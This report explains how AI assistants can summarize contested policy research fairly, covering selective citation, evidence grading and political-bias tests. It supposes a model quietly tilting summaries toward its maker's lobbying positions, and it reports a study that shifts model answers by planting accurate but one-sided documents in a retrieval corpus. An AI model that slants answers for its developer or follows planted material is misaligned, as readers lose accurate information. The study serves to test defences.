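### A propagandist who shares only real results

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates what happens when selection continues for years. Its motivating example is the tobacco industry, whose research committee in 1954 sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed favourable research.

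In the model, scientists compare an established action, which succeeds half the time, with a new one that is slightly better. Each round, the scientists who favour the new action test it a set number of times, share the results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no tests and start out doubting the new action. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that makes the new action look worse.

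In many of the simulations, the scientists became almost certain of the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Weatherall and colleagues describe this as a tug of war:

new belief = propagandist's effect × scientists' effect × old belief

On average the propagandist's effect is below 1 and the scientists' is above 1, so the outcome depends on which is stronger. Small studies help the propagandist most. If the new action succeeds 55 percent of the time, about 26 percent of ten-trial studies will show it failing more often than it succeeds. With 100 trials the figure is 13 percent, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1 percent.

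More research doesn't always help policymakers. If they listen to a fixed number of scientists, adding scientists gives a propagandist more misleading results to share. Policymakers do better when they hear from more scientists, when the real effect is larger, and when researchers put the same resources into fewer, larger studies.

The model also includes a "fair" journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist reported two results at random, and often much more slowly. An assistant that quotes one study for each side, whatever the balance of the research, would have the same effect.

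The policymakers in this model apply Bayes' rule to each result without considering why the propagandist sent it. A reader who corrected for selection would be harder to fool, and Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying such readers in future work. The model also has only one propagandist, while AI policy has advocates on several sides. It assumes that the scientists' studies are unbiased, but companies run much AI research themselves. It also assumes that the truth stays fixed, but companies replace their AI models every few months. On many questions about AI, there are too few studies to select from. The simulation shows how accurate citations can mislead a legislature, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

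### Is this an attack on the speaker?

An advocate could object that an argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it, and that discounting a study because a lobbyist cited it attacks the lobbyist.

The same correction would apply even to a neutral professor who showed a class the most striking of ten studies. Learning that at least one of ten studies found an effect is different from learning that a particular study did. As long as favourable results are more likely when the claim is true, the corrected ratio stays above 1, so the cited study still supports the claim, if only slightly.

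The objection is right about a reader who goes further and uses "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to ignore all unwelcome evidence, which Yudkowsky warns against. Someone who already knows the field has no reason to assume from a contrary study that there are hidden studies on the other side, and should address the study itself.

The discount also has to end once the reader can see all the studies. An assistant that has found all 20 chatbot studies should weigh them without regard to which five the campaign group cited. Giving those five less weight than equally good studies that the group left out would penalize them for being useful to an advocate.

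### Rating the whole body of evidence

Real studies differ too much in quality for an assistant simply to count them. Medicine has a widely used method for judging the quality of evidence, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate the certainty of the whole body of evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment, starts at low. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating. They can also raise it, for example if the effect is very large.

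The table applies the five reasons to the claim that AI has reduced the employment of young workers in exposed occupations.

| Reason to lower the rating | What reviewers ask | The evidence on entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could the way researchers did the studies have distorted the results? | Adjusting for education halves the gap in the main US payroll data |
| Inconsistency | Do results differ without a good explanation? | From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data and 2.2 in a national survey |
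| Indirectness | Do the studies cover the people, systems and outcomes in the claim? | The Danish records end before companies widely used AI agents |
| Imprecision | Is the range of plausible effects wide? | The national survey's confidence interval includes zero |
| Publication bias | Are studies with unwelcome results missing? | Nobody knows how many such studies researchers have left unpublished |

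None of these studies is randomized, so the rating would start at low. Observational studies start there partly because of problems like the education one, so a reviewer shouldn't lower the rating for it again. The unexplained difference between the two American sources could reasonably lower the rating to very low. That would mean the true effect may be quite different from the estimates, not that AI has had no effect. A narrower claim, that employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell at the firms in the payroll data, deserves far more confidence because it doesn't depend on what caused the fall.

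The biases assessed in GRADE also lower the likelihood ratio. A biased design raises p0, the chance of a favourable result when the claim is false. If bias raises p0 from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio for a single study falls from 3 to 1.2. Publication bias is selection by researchers and journals, so it remains a reason for caution even after the assistant has found every published study and stopped discounting for the advocate's choice.

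GRADE suits AI policy less well than medicine. A drug stays the same for decades, but AI models change so quickly that reviewers would lower almost every rating for indirectness. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a rare disaster, so certainty will also be low for some of the most serious risks. GRADE handles this by rating the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a precaution on weak evidence if the danger is severe and the precaution is cheap. An advocate who argues that "the evidence is low-certainty, so we should do nothing" has not weighed the danger against the cost of the precaution.

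### When several papers count as one

The calculations so far assume that studies are independent. If two papers, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, analyse the same data and would always agree, the second adds nothing. Their joint ratio is therefore 3 rather than 9, and for five such papers it is still 3 rather than 243.

Most overlap is only partial. For papers of equal precision, a standard formula gives the number of independent studies that they are worth:

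effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between the papers' errors. If r is 0.8, five papers provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent studies, and if r is 0.5, about as much as 1.7. An assistant will seldom know r, but it can find out whether papers share a dataset. For example, an advocate could cite the Stanford team's paper on entry-level jobs, its summary and its follow-up note as separate sources, but together they are close to one study.

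A second paper on the same data can still add evidence if it analyzes the data differently and reaches the same answer, because the result is then less likely to depend on the choices made in either analysis. Studies that use different data can still share a weakness if, for example, they all use the same list of jobs exposed to AI, since a mistake in the list affects all of them.

Repetition also mattered in the propagandist model, where policymakers could count the same result twice, once when a scientist shared it and again when the propagandist did. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policymakers who listened to many scientists.

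### Can models judge the strength of evidence?

An assistant that follows this method has to judge how much each study proves. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (October 2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues tested this with 96,000 biological hypotheses, such as that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. A model saw up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment they didn't show the model.

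Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were fairly good at ranking hypotheses. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would assign the true one a higher probability about 75 and 74 percent of the time, respectively. Their probabilities were much worse. Measured by average squared distance from the truth, neither model did significantly better than always answering 50 percent. The probabilities tended to be too low, partly because the models weren't told that half the hypotheses were true. Telling them to start from 50 percent improved the probabilities a little but made the rankings worse.

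The models also changed their estimates by more than a single result justified. The worst was the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. Its changes were about eight times too large on a log-odds scale. An assistant that overreacts in this way will also give too much weight to a study selected by an advocate.

Igoe and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Edison Scientific, then trained Qwen3 to give accurate probabilities, and it overtook both larger models. But when they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones, although its probabilities stayed sensible. Such training would therefore probably not carry over from biology to research on AI policy. The test also used tidy one-line results that no advocate had selected. For now, an assistant can reasonably say which of two studies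 is stronger, but users shouldn't rely on its probabilities unless it shows how it calculated them.

Judging whether a study's design supports its conclusion is a different skill. Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested it in September 2026 in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, using a system called ARGUS, built mainly on the older model GPT-4o. ARGUS audits studies that compare changes in places that adopted a policy with changes in places that didn't. Such a comparison depends on assumptions, for instance that both groups would have changed in the same way without the policy. For each of 11 assumptions and design requirements, ARGUS looks for relevant passages in the paper and rates the risk as low, medium or high, or gives no rating if it finds none.

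The researchers wrote a short invented study and planted one flaw at a time. ARGUS caught eight of 11, while a keyword search caught two. In all three cases ARGUS missed, the researchers had deleted the supporting evidence, so it found nothing to assess. When they gave the same model the whole text and asked about each requirement separately, it caught all 11.

ARGUS had more trouble with real papers. Two people rated five economics papers on the same 11 points and resolved their disagreements. ARGUS abstained on 22 of the 55 ratings, although both people had found relevant evidence for 19 of those. Its ratings were harsher than the human ones on 25 of the other 33 and milder on none. It gave 24 high-risk ratings, while the human raters gave two across all 55.

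Much of this severity came from ARGUS treating a failed search as a fault in the paper. When it found only loosely related passages, it usually marked a check as not done and rated the risk as high. Changing those ratings to medium raised the number that matched the human ratings from 8 to 25 of 33, but rating everything medium would have matched 26.

Despite the title, none of the real papers evaluates climate policy in the narrow sense, and five papers are too few to measure accuracy. GPT-4o may not be the only model that is this harsh. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 into the same system, the model caught every flaw they had planted by rewriting a passage, but in 18 of 22 cases it also objected to the version without the flaw.

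An assistant that audited only the industry association's sources this severely would make the association's case look weak, even if its studies were as good as the campaign group's. The assistant should also distinguish "the researchers did not check this" from "I found no passage about it."

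## Writing a summary that is fair to each side and to the evidence

After weighing the evidence, an assistant has to summarize it for an aide who may not like the answer. Developers and the US government have both published views on how it should do this.

### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. On political questions, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones and not volunteer its own opinions, while staying accurate on sensitive subjects. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, told models to take an objective point of view by default, pursue no agenda of their own and give each position attention in proportion to its support.

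These instructions are ambiguous. If nine in ten specialists accept a finding, "balanced" could mean giving each side half the summary or giving nine tenths of it to the majority view. OpenAI's wording suggests the second reading but leaves unclear whose support counts, since economists, AI researchers and voters may lean different ways on the same bill.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. The second advantage matters more for policy summaries than for most tasks, because a reader who suspects bias can check whether an assistant followed a rule such as "say how many comparable studies each side left out," but can't easily check whether it used good judgement.

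The document also rejects help that is "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt." An assistant that answers every policy question with "experts disagree" will offend few people but tell them very little. The document is a statement of intent, though, and its preface warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

### What the US government asks for

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government." It bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas," as quoted in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Under the order, models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be nonpartisan, so developers may not deliberately build in ideological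 judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy for the whole market. According to the FTC (2026), a company may be breaking the law against deceptive business practices if it skews its AI's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons.

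According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC starts from the premise that AI companies have told users, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to do what users ask. A company that secretly steers answers towards some other aim may therefore be deceiving them. Ordinary mistakes by the model don't count as deception, though a company could still get into trouble for misstating how often they happen. A company can protect itself by disclosing its model's aims, but a notice buried in the terms of service may not be enough. It can't excuse the steering by saying that a state law required it. The FTC's main example is Colorado's AI law, which it thinks could push developers to alter outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

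Under this theory, a developer would be at risk if it secretly trained its model to play down studies unwelcome to one party, but not if its model merely summarized mixed evidence badly. It is less clear how the FTC would distinguish these cases. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy" or "objectivity."

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, give three reasons, taken from a comment that EFF filed with two other groups. They argue that the government would violate the First Amendment by judging which outputs are accurate, that the FTC can't override state laws unless Congress gives it that power, and that vague rules would let officials pressure companies into favouring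 the administration's views. They point out that the FTC concedes that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw."

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, disagrees with EFF about state laws but shares its worry about speech. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, Purnell and Thierer (2026) agree with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI rules is a problem and that Colorado has gone too far. But they say that to enforce the policy, officials would have to decide whether a company's stated ideology matches its code and its model's outputs. They expect future administrations to use that power against views they dislike.

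Purnell and Thierer also compare AI models to video games, which may promote political values without announcing them to buyers. The comparison doesn't suit the aide's case well, because someone who asks an assistant for a summary is relying on it to learn what researchers have found about safety audits, and few people play video games for that purpose.

Public comments on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, 2026. At the end of August the Federal Register still listed no effective date for the statement, and there is no sign of a final version since then.

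### Equal space or the weight of the evidence

Giving each side equal space can misrepresent the evidence, a problem known as false balance. Suppose 18 of 20 comparable studies find that a safety test catches dangerous behaviour in AI models, and two find that it doesn't. A summary with one paragraph for each side would make the evidence look evenly split, even if every sentence in it were true.

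A summary that follows the evidence may read like advocacy for one side. This risk is greater when one side relies more on research than the other. Furnas and colleagues found that congressional committees cite more science under Democratic control, so an assistant that gives research a lot of weight may look partisan to many Republicans, even when it reports the research correctly.

When a summary favours one side, a reader can't tell from it alone whether the evidence does too or the assistant is biased. Comparing summaries on several topics tells the reader more, because the evidence seldom favours the same side every time. For example, the estimate that the EU's AI Act would cost €31 billion came from a critic of regulation, while the claim that 95 percent of AI pilots fail appealed to people who think AI is oversold. Both claims go well beyond their sources, so an assistant that objected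 to only one would be applying its standards unevenly.

### Separating facts from values

An assistant can reduce the conflict between balance and accuracy in four steps:

1. Separate the questions of fact from the questions of value.
2. On questions of fact, report the state of the evidence, however lopsided it is.
3. On questions of value, state each position in terms that its supporters would accept.
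4. Point out flaws in either side's use of sources by the same test.

The dispute over the FTC's proposal, for example, includes a factual question, whether Colorado's law leads companies to alter their models' answers. It also includes a question that is largely about values, whether a government agency should judge the objectivity of AI, and a legal question, whether the FTC can override state law. On the legal question, the assistant should give each side's argument and say that no court has yet tested the FTC's theory, if that is still so.

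Advocates often treat these questions as one. "The Colorado law forces AI to lie, so Washington must step in" combines a factual claim with a view about who should govern. Someone could accept the factual claim and still reject the view about who should govern, as Purnell and Thierer more or less do.

On the factual question, the assistant should report that there is little evidence. The FTC's announcement says the law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output" of their models, but it doesn't name a company that has done so. The claim is a reasonable prediction, since a developer facing liability might well change its model.

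For the value question, a fair summary might say, "Supporters think people are entitled to know when a company has built a political aim into a product they rely on for facts. Opponents think a government that can punish biased answers will end up punishing answers it dislikes." A useful check is whether each side would accept the description of its own view. "Opponents want to protect woke AI" and "supporters want to control what AI says" both fail that check.

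The fourth step needs the most care, because it is tempting to find one fault on each side and stop. In this dispute the assistant could report the following:

- The FTC's statement relies on a figure of over 90 percent for users who don't fact-check AI answers. According to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, it took the figure from a Forbes column that cites research by Anthropic. The assistant should go to the research itself and see what the figure counts.
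- R Street's comment says that most of more than 1,800 pending AI bills are regulatory, but gives no source for "most." Eight of its 17 notes cite work by Purnell or Thierer, and one gives a publication date in August 2028.
- EFF's post says that the FTC's remedy for speech concerns makes the harm worse, but doesn't explain the remedy. Readers of the post alone wouldn't learn that companies can avoid liability by disclosing their models' aims.

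The impossible date is a typing error and doesn't belong in a summary. Self-citation isn't a fault if the cited work is sound. EFF's omission matters more, because a reader might judge the proposal differently after hearing about the disclosure option. A summary should apply the same test to both sides, even if that means reporting four serious flaws on one side and one on the other.

### Can a summary be neutral?

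Arguably, no summary can be fully neutral, because the writer has to choose what to leave out, what to put first and what to call things. The FTC describes its subject as the "suppression of accuracy," while Colorado's supporters would probably talk about preventing discrimination. Even following the first of the four steps means taking a side in some disputes, because people disagree about which questions the evidence has settled. The political centre also differs from place to place, so a position that sounds moderate in Brussels may sound radical in Texas.

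The usual reply is that some summaries are still much more neutral than others. In a 2025 paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It*, Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible but can be approximated. In the Colorado case, an assistant can say that the law may make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use AI. Both sides could accept that description, even though neither would choose it for its own campaign material.

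This reply works better for wording than for the choice of subject. If an aide asks about the costs of a bill, a summary that covers only costs will be incomplete, however neutral its wording. The assistant can answer the question and add a sentence on what the bill is meant to achieve.

### True documents, one-sided answers

The documents an assistant retrieves can bias its summary. Yang, Dong and colleagues measured this in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (October 2026) with 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription. The system searched a collection of about 52,000 documents, to which the researchers added short documents that all argued for the same side.

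The added documents were one-sided but accurate. Two people checked 252 of the 588 that the researchers had prepared, and all 252 passed after the two settled their disagreements. A fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with them, just as someone checking footnotes would find nothing wrong with the campaign group's three audit studies.

At the highest dose there were seven added documents per topic. These made up an average of 18.9 percent of the topic's documents from ProCon, a collection of arguments on public controversies, but less than 1 percent of everything the system could search. Another model classified each answer as for, against or neutral, which gave a score between −1 and +1:

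stance score = (answers for − answers against) ÷ all valid answers

The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored +0.04 without any added documents. The table shows its scores at the highest dose with different repairs.

| Repair | Added documents argue for | Added documents argue against |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| Tell the model to weigh both sides | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Fix the mix of documents | +0.15 | +0.04 |
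| Both | +0.02 | +0.02 |

A score of +0.37 means that answers in favour outnumbered answers against by 37 percentage points. Without a repair, the model read five documents per question, of which only one or two on average were added. Even two added documents per topic detectably moved the score. Four other models, from DeepSeek, Google, Meta and Moonshot, also shifted in the direction of the added documents, although Google's Gemma shifted much less when those documents argued against.

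The most effective single fix was to balance the documents the model received. A small classifier labelled the top 20 search results, and the system gave the model two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. If the top 20 didn't include enough of one kind, the system looked as far as the fiftieth result. Telling the model to be fair did much less by itself, especially when the added documents were opposing ones, because an instruction doesn't give the model arguments it hasn't seen.

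Choosing documents with varied content isn't a substitute either, because articles can make different arguments for the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues tried a standard method that avoids picking documents with similar content. When the added documents argued against the proposition, this method let through slightly fewer of them than the quota did, but the answers still leaned to −0.15.

Using the quota and the instruction to weigh both sides together also improved answers when nobody had added anything. GPT-5.4 rated their coverage of the arguments 4.5 out of 5, up from 4.0, with no clear change in accuracy. Two human raters who saw a sample of the answers also rated coverage higher with both repairs.

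The experiment probably makes assistants look more helpless than they are. The prompt required an answer of three to five sentences based only on the documents and forbade saying that the documents were insufficient. A real assistant could warn the user or search again. A score near zero is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because it would result if half the answers were strongly for and half strongly against.

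The classifier made mistakes too. On a question about electronic voting machines, two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier labelled both as opposing because of the attack, and used them to fill the opposing places. The model then read four documents in favour, all of them added, one neutral and none against. Without the quota, it would have read three added documents. Advocacy writing often argues for one policy by attacking another, so this mistake could be common in practice.

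### When a quota would distort

Yang and colleagues chose only questions without a generally accepted answer, so they did not test the quota on questions where the evidence strongly favors one side. On those questions, the quota could create the false balance it is meant to prevent.

Take the 20 invented studies of a safety test, 18 favourable and two not. Suppose they are independent, each favourable study multiplies the odds that the test works by 3 and each of the others by 0.5, as with the ordinary studies in the audit example. Starting from even odds:

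all 20 studies: 3¹⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 97 million to 1

two of each: 3² × 0.5² = 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent

Real studies share flaws, so the 97 million figure isn't believable. But even if those flaws greatly weakened the evidence, someone who read all 20 studies would be close to certain, while someone who read only the four chosen by the quota would have good reason to doubt. The "fair" journalist in Weatherall and colleagues' simulation, who always reported one result for each side, slowed policymakers down for the same reason.

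A quota also helps whichever side has less evidence. An advocate with only two weak documents gets two places out of five, the same as an opponent with 50 strong ones. And because a quota assumes two sides, a classifier would have to label every view "for" or "against," even though some legislators considering the audit bill might want it limited to the largest models or prefer a rule on reporting incidents.

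A quota of documents from each side is better suited to collecting arguments about values than findings about facts. For facts, the assistant should find all the comparable studies and report how they divide. It can still use a quota to check its answer. If the answer changes a lot when it reads two documents from each side instead of the top five search results, the answer depends heavily on what the search happened to return.

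### Why the sources disagree

A quota treats every disagreement as a clash of opinions, but sources can conflict for other reasons. *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a 2025 paper by Cattan and colleagues, separates five main cases. In one, the sources a search returns don't conflict. The table shows the other four, with examples from disputes covered earlier.

| Why sources differ | Example | What a summary should do |
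|---|---|---|
| They answer different parts of the question | No broad loss of US jobs, but a shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations | Report both and say whom each covers |
| One is out of date | The 2025 and 2026 versions of the Danish study of chatbots and jobs | Use the newer one, and say so if an advocate cites the older |
| One is unreliable | The preprint on materials scientists that MIT disowned | Say why nobody should rely on it |
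| Opinions or research results really conflict | How much of the shortfall in young workers' jobs AI has caused | Give both views and explain what divides them |

Cattan and colleagues found that models often failed to respond appropriately for the type of conflict. Telling them to reason about the conflict first helped, but there was still a lot of room for improvement.

Shortening a summary can bring back problems that the assistant has already fixed. Conditions such as "in one company" or "before 2025" are usually cut first, and models tend to drop these anyway. If the assistant cuts one side's conditions and keeps the other's, the summary becomes unfair as well as inaccurate. For example, "Audits reduce failures, though a small study of uncertain relevance suggests they may drive some start-ups abroad" presents the first claim as settled and heavily qualifies the second. When a user asks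 for a shorter version, the assistant should return to its notes on the studies and choose again what matters most, because trimming the long summary sentence by sentence makes these errors likely.

### When the assistant's maker has a stake

AI companies take part in the debate over AI regulation and also make the assistants that summarize it. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence on "policy issues and industry norms." An aide who asks Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini about an AI bill may be using a product whose maker has lobbied on that bill.

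A model developed by a company that opposes a bill might dwell on the bill's costs, while one developed by a company that supports it might dwell on the dangers the bill is meant to address. A model could pick up this bias without anyone intending it, from training documents in which its developer's views appear often or from staff who share those views and rate its answers. A developer worried about appearances could also overcorrect and make its model unfairly hard on the developer's position.

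No published study seems to have measured whether assistants tilt summaries of AI policy towards their makers' positions. One test would be to give the same reports to assistants whose makers took opposite sides on a bill and check whether each summary favours the position of that assistant's maker. This would miss a tilt towards a position that all the makers share, for example if every large developer opposed the bill.

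Until someone has done this, disclosure is a reasonable precaution. A useful notice would appear in the answer and state what position the company took on the specific bill and where to read it. It could read, "The company that makes this assistant has lobbied against this bill. Its submission is on the committee's website." A general warning under every answer would be easy to ignore, and the FTC makes a similar point about notices buried in the terms of service. If the FTC adopts its proposal, it might have a case against a company that secretly trained its model to favour its lobbying positions, because users don't ask for that or expect it. This is uncertain because the proposal concentrates on ideological aims.

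An assistant may not know what its maker has said, especially about a recent bill. It can often look this up, since agencies such as the FTC post the comments they receive on a public website. If it can't find out, it should say that it doesn't know.

The aide learns from a disclosure that the summary may be tilted, but not by how much or in which sentence. The aide can check more with the evidence itself, so a summary on a subject where the AI model's maker has a stake should link each important claim to its source and list all the studies found.

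### An example

The legislative aide's two reports can show how the steps fit together. All the studies below are invented. The campaign group writes:

> Three studies prove that outside audits prevent serious AI failures. Every month without this law puts the public at risk.

The industry association writes:

> Groundbreaking research from a leading university shows that audits drive start-ups abroad. This bill would hand the future of AI to our rivals.

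A poor summary might read:

> Experts are divided on AI audits. Supporters point to several studies showing that audits prevent serious failures, while critics cite research from a leading university showing that they drive start-ups abroad. Both sides raise valid concerns, and more research is needed.

The assistant that wrote this read only the two reports. One that also traced the claims and searched for other studies could write:

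> It is unclear whether outside audits reduce serious failures at AI companies. Of eight comparable studies, three found fewer failures and five found no clear change. The campaign group cites only the three that found fewer failures. In those three, auditors could test the model before its release, while in four of the other five they could only read the company's documents. That may explain the difference, but no study has compared the two kinds of audit directly, and the bill doesn't say which kind it would require. There is also little evidence on whether audits drive AI start-ups abroad. The industry association relies on one study of privacy audits at software companies, in which six of 40 audited start-ups moved abroad, compared with four of 40 unaudited ones. That difference could easily be chance. Supporters of the bill give more weight to preventing rare but serious harm, even before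 the evidence is complete, while opponents give more weight to keeping new companies in the country and avoiding delays. The company that makes this assistant has lobbied against the bill.

The table gives the reason for each change.

| Poor summary | Better summary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts are divided" | Three of eight studies found fewer failures | The aide can see how the findings divide |
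| "Several studies" | The campaign group cites only the three | The omission changes the picture |
| "Showing that audits prevent" | "It is unclear whether" | The studies conflict, so the group's "prove" is too strong |
| "Research from a leading university" | 40 audited start-ups, privacy audits, a small difference | The methods matter more than the name |
| "Both sides raise valid concerns" | What each side gives more weight to | The aide can see which part is a choice between values |
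| "More research is needed" | No study has compared the two kinds of audit | The aide learns which research is missing |
| Nothing on the type of audit | The bill doesn't say which kind it would require | Legislators could amend the bill |
| Nothing on the assistant's maker | Its maker has lobbied against the bill | The aide can allow for a possible tilt |

The better summary treats the industry association's study more critically than the campaign group's three, because a study of privacy audits at software companies is less relevant to an AI bill. The same test would have favoured the association if it had cited a large study of AI start-ups.

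If an aide has time for only one sentence, the summary could be: "Three of eight studies found that outside audits reduce serious AI failures, and auditors could test the model in all three; there is little evidence on whether audits drive AI start-ups abroad."

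## Testing whether an assistant does this well

An assistant could summarize one pair of reports well by luck, so a proper test needs hundreds of answers. AI companies and academics have published several tests that cover part of what the aide's assistant has to do. The companies' tests measure whether a model treats political sides alike, but they barely check whether its claims about research are true.

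### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Paired Prompts, a method in which testers send a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions. The set covers 150 topics in US politics and nine kinds of task, for 1,350 pairs in total. Many of the tasks are to write persuasive essays, stories or jokes, but some, such as finding research that backs up a position, resemble the legislative aide's request.

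Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. According to the technical notes in Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, it graded even-handedness by comparing the two answers and judging whether the first was better, the second was better, or they were similarly helpful. A pair passed if the grader gave "similarly helpful" a probability of at least 50 percent. The other two criteria were how far an answer acknowledged opposing perspectives and whether it refused the request, and the grader scored each answer separately on these.

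| Model | Even-handed pairs | Answers with opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation), which includes instructions to be even-handed. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so this may explain some of the five-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

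Newer Claude models score about as high or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports 98.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Out of 1,350 pairs, Mythos 5.1 failed about 23 and Mythos 5 about 69.

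The improvement came from requests for funny stories arguing a political position and requests to convince the user of one, so it isn't evidence that the newer model summarizes research more fairly. Scores this close to 100 percent also leave the test little room to distinguish between good models.

### When the graders disagreed

Anthropic checked its grader, Sonnet 4.5, by having other models score the answers to 250 of the prompts. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs, and Opus 4.1 agreed on 94 percent. In a similar exercise, people agreed with each other 85 percent of the time.

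Because most pairs pass, two graders would often agree even if they passed pairs at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, which, given their 92 percent agreement, implies that the two graders would have agreed about 82 percent of the time by chance. Their agreement is therefore better than chance, but much less impressive than it first looks.

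As graders, Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic staff read the disputed answers to find out why, and the company describes their findings in an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and disputed, and it had also passed pairs in which one side got a better argument with more evidence. Claude failed both kinds. Llama 4's score of 66 percent therefore depends partly on the grader, and a model can look fair to a lenient grader by being vague.

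### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for instance, the neutral question is about the role of the border in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded."

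The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checked each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing without good reason. It then scored the answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than earlier ones. Charged questions produced the most bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones.

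OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all responses, on any subject, show signs of political bias. If only one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 percent of all responses would be 10 percent of the political ones.

The fault of uneven coverage is similar to selective citation, and OpenAI recognizes that an answer can be biased through "selective evidence" even when each fact is correct. But the test leaves out web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. An assistant that summarizes policy research depends on those systems, so a low bias score is weak evidence of which studies it would find.

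### Tests that use source documents

ConflictScore does use documents. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into single claims and have a model label each source document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. They calculate two scores, both better when lower:

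count score = claims in conflict ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over claims of [contradicting ÷ (supporting + contradicting)]

Of the 20 invented studies of a safety test, 18 found that it catches dangerous behaviour and two found that it doesn't. An assistant gets a count score of 1 whether it writes "the test works" or "the test doesn't work," but its ratio score is 0.1 for the first claim and 0.9 for the second. Neither score accounts for study quality, so two careless studies count as much as two excellent ones.

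The labelling works well. On 2,293 examples collected from five older datasets, Gemini 3.5 Flash found 90 percent of the conflicts, and 98 percent of the conflicts it reported were real. Three models then received conflicting documents on 100 topics and wrote three-paragraph reports. About half of the claims in the reports were in conflict. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement hardly helped. GPT-5.4-Mini's count score fell from 0.51 to 0.50, and the most detailed instructions raised Qwen3-32B's from 0.54 to 0.56.

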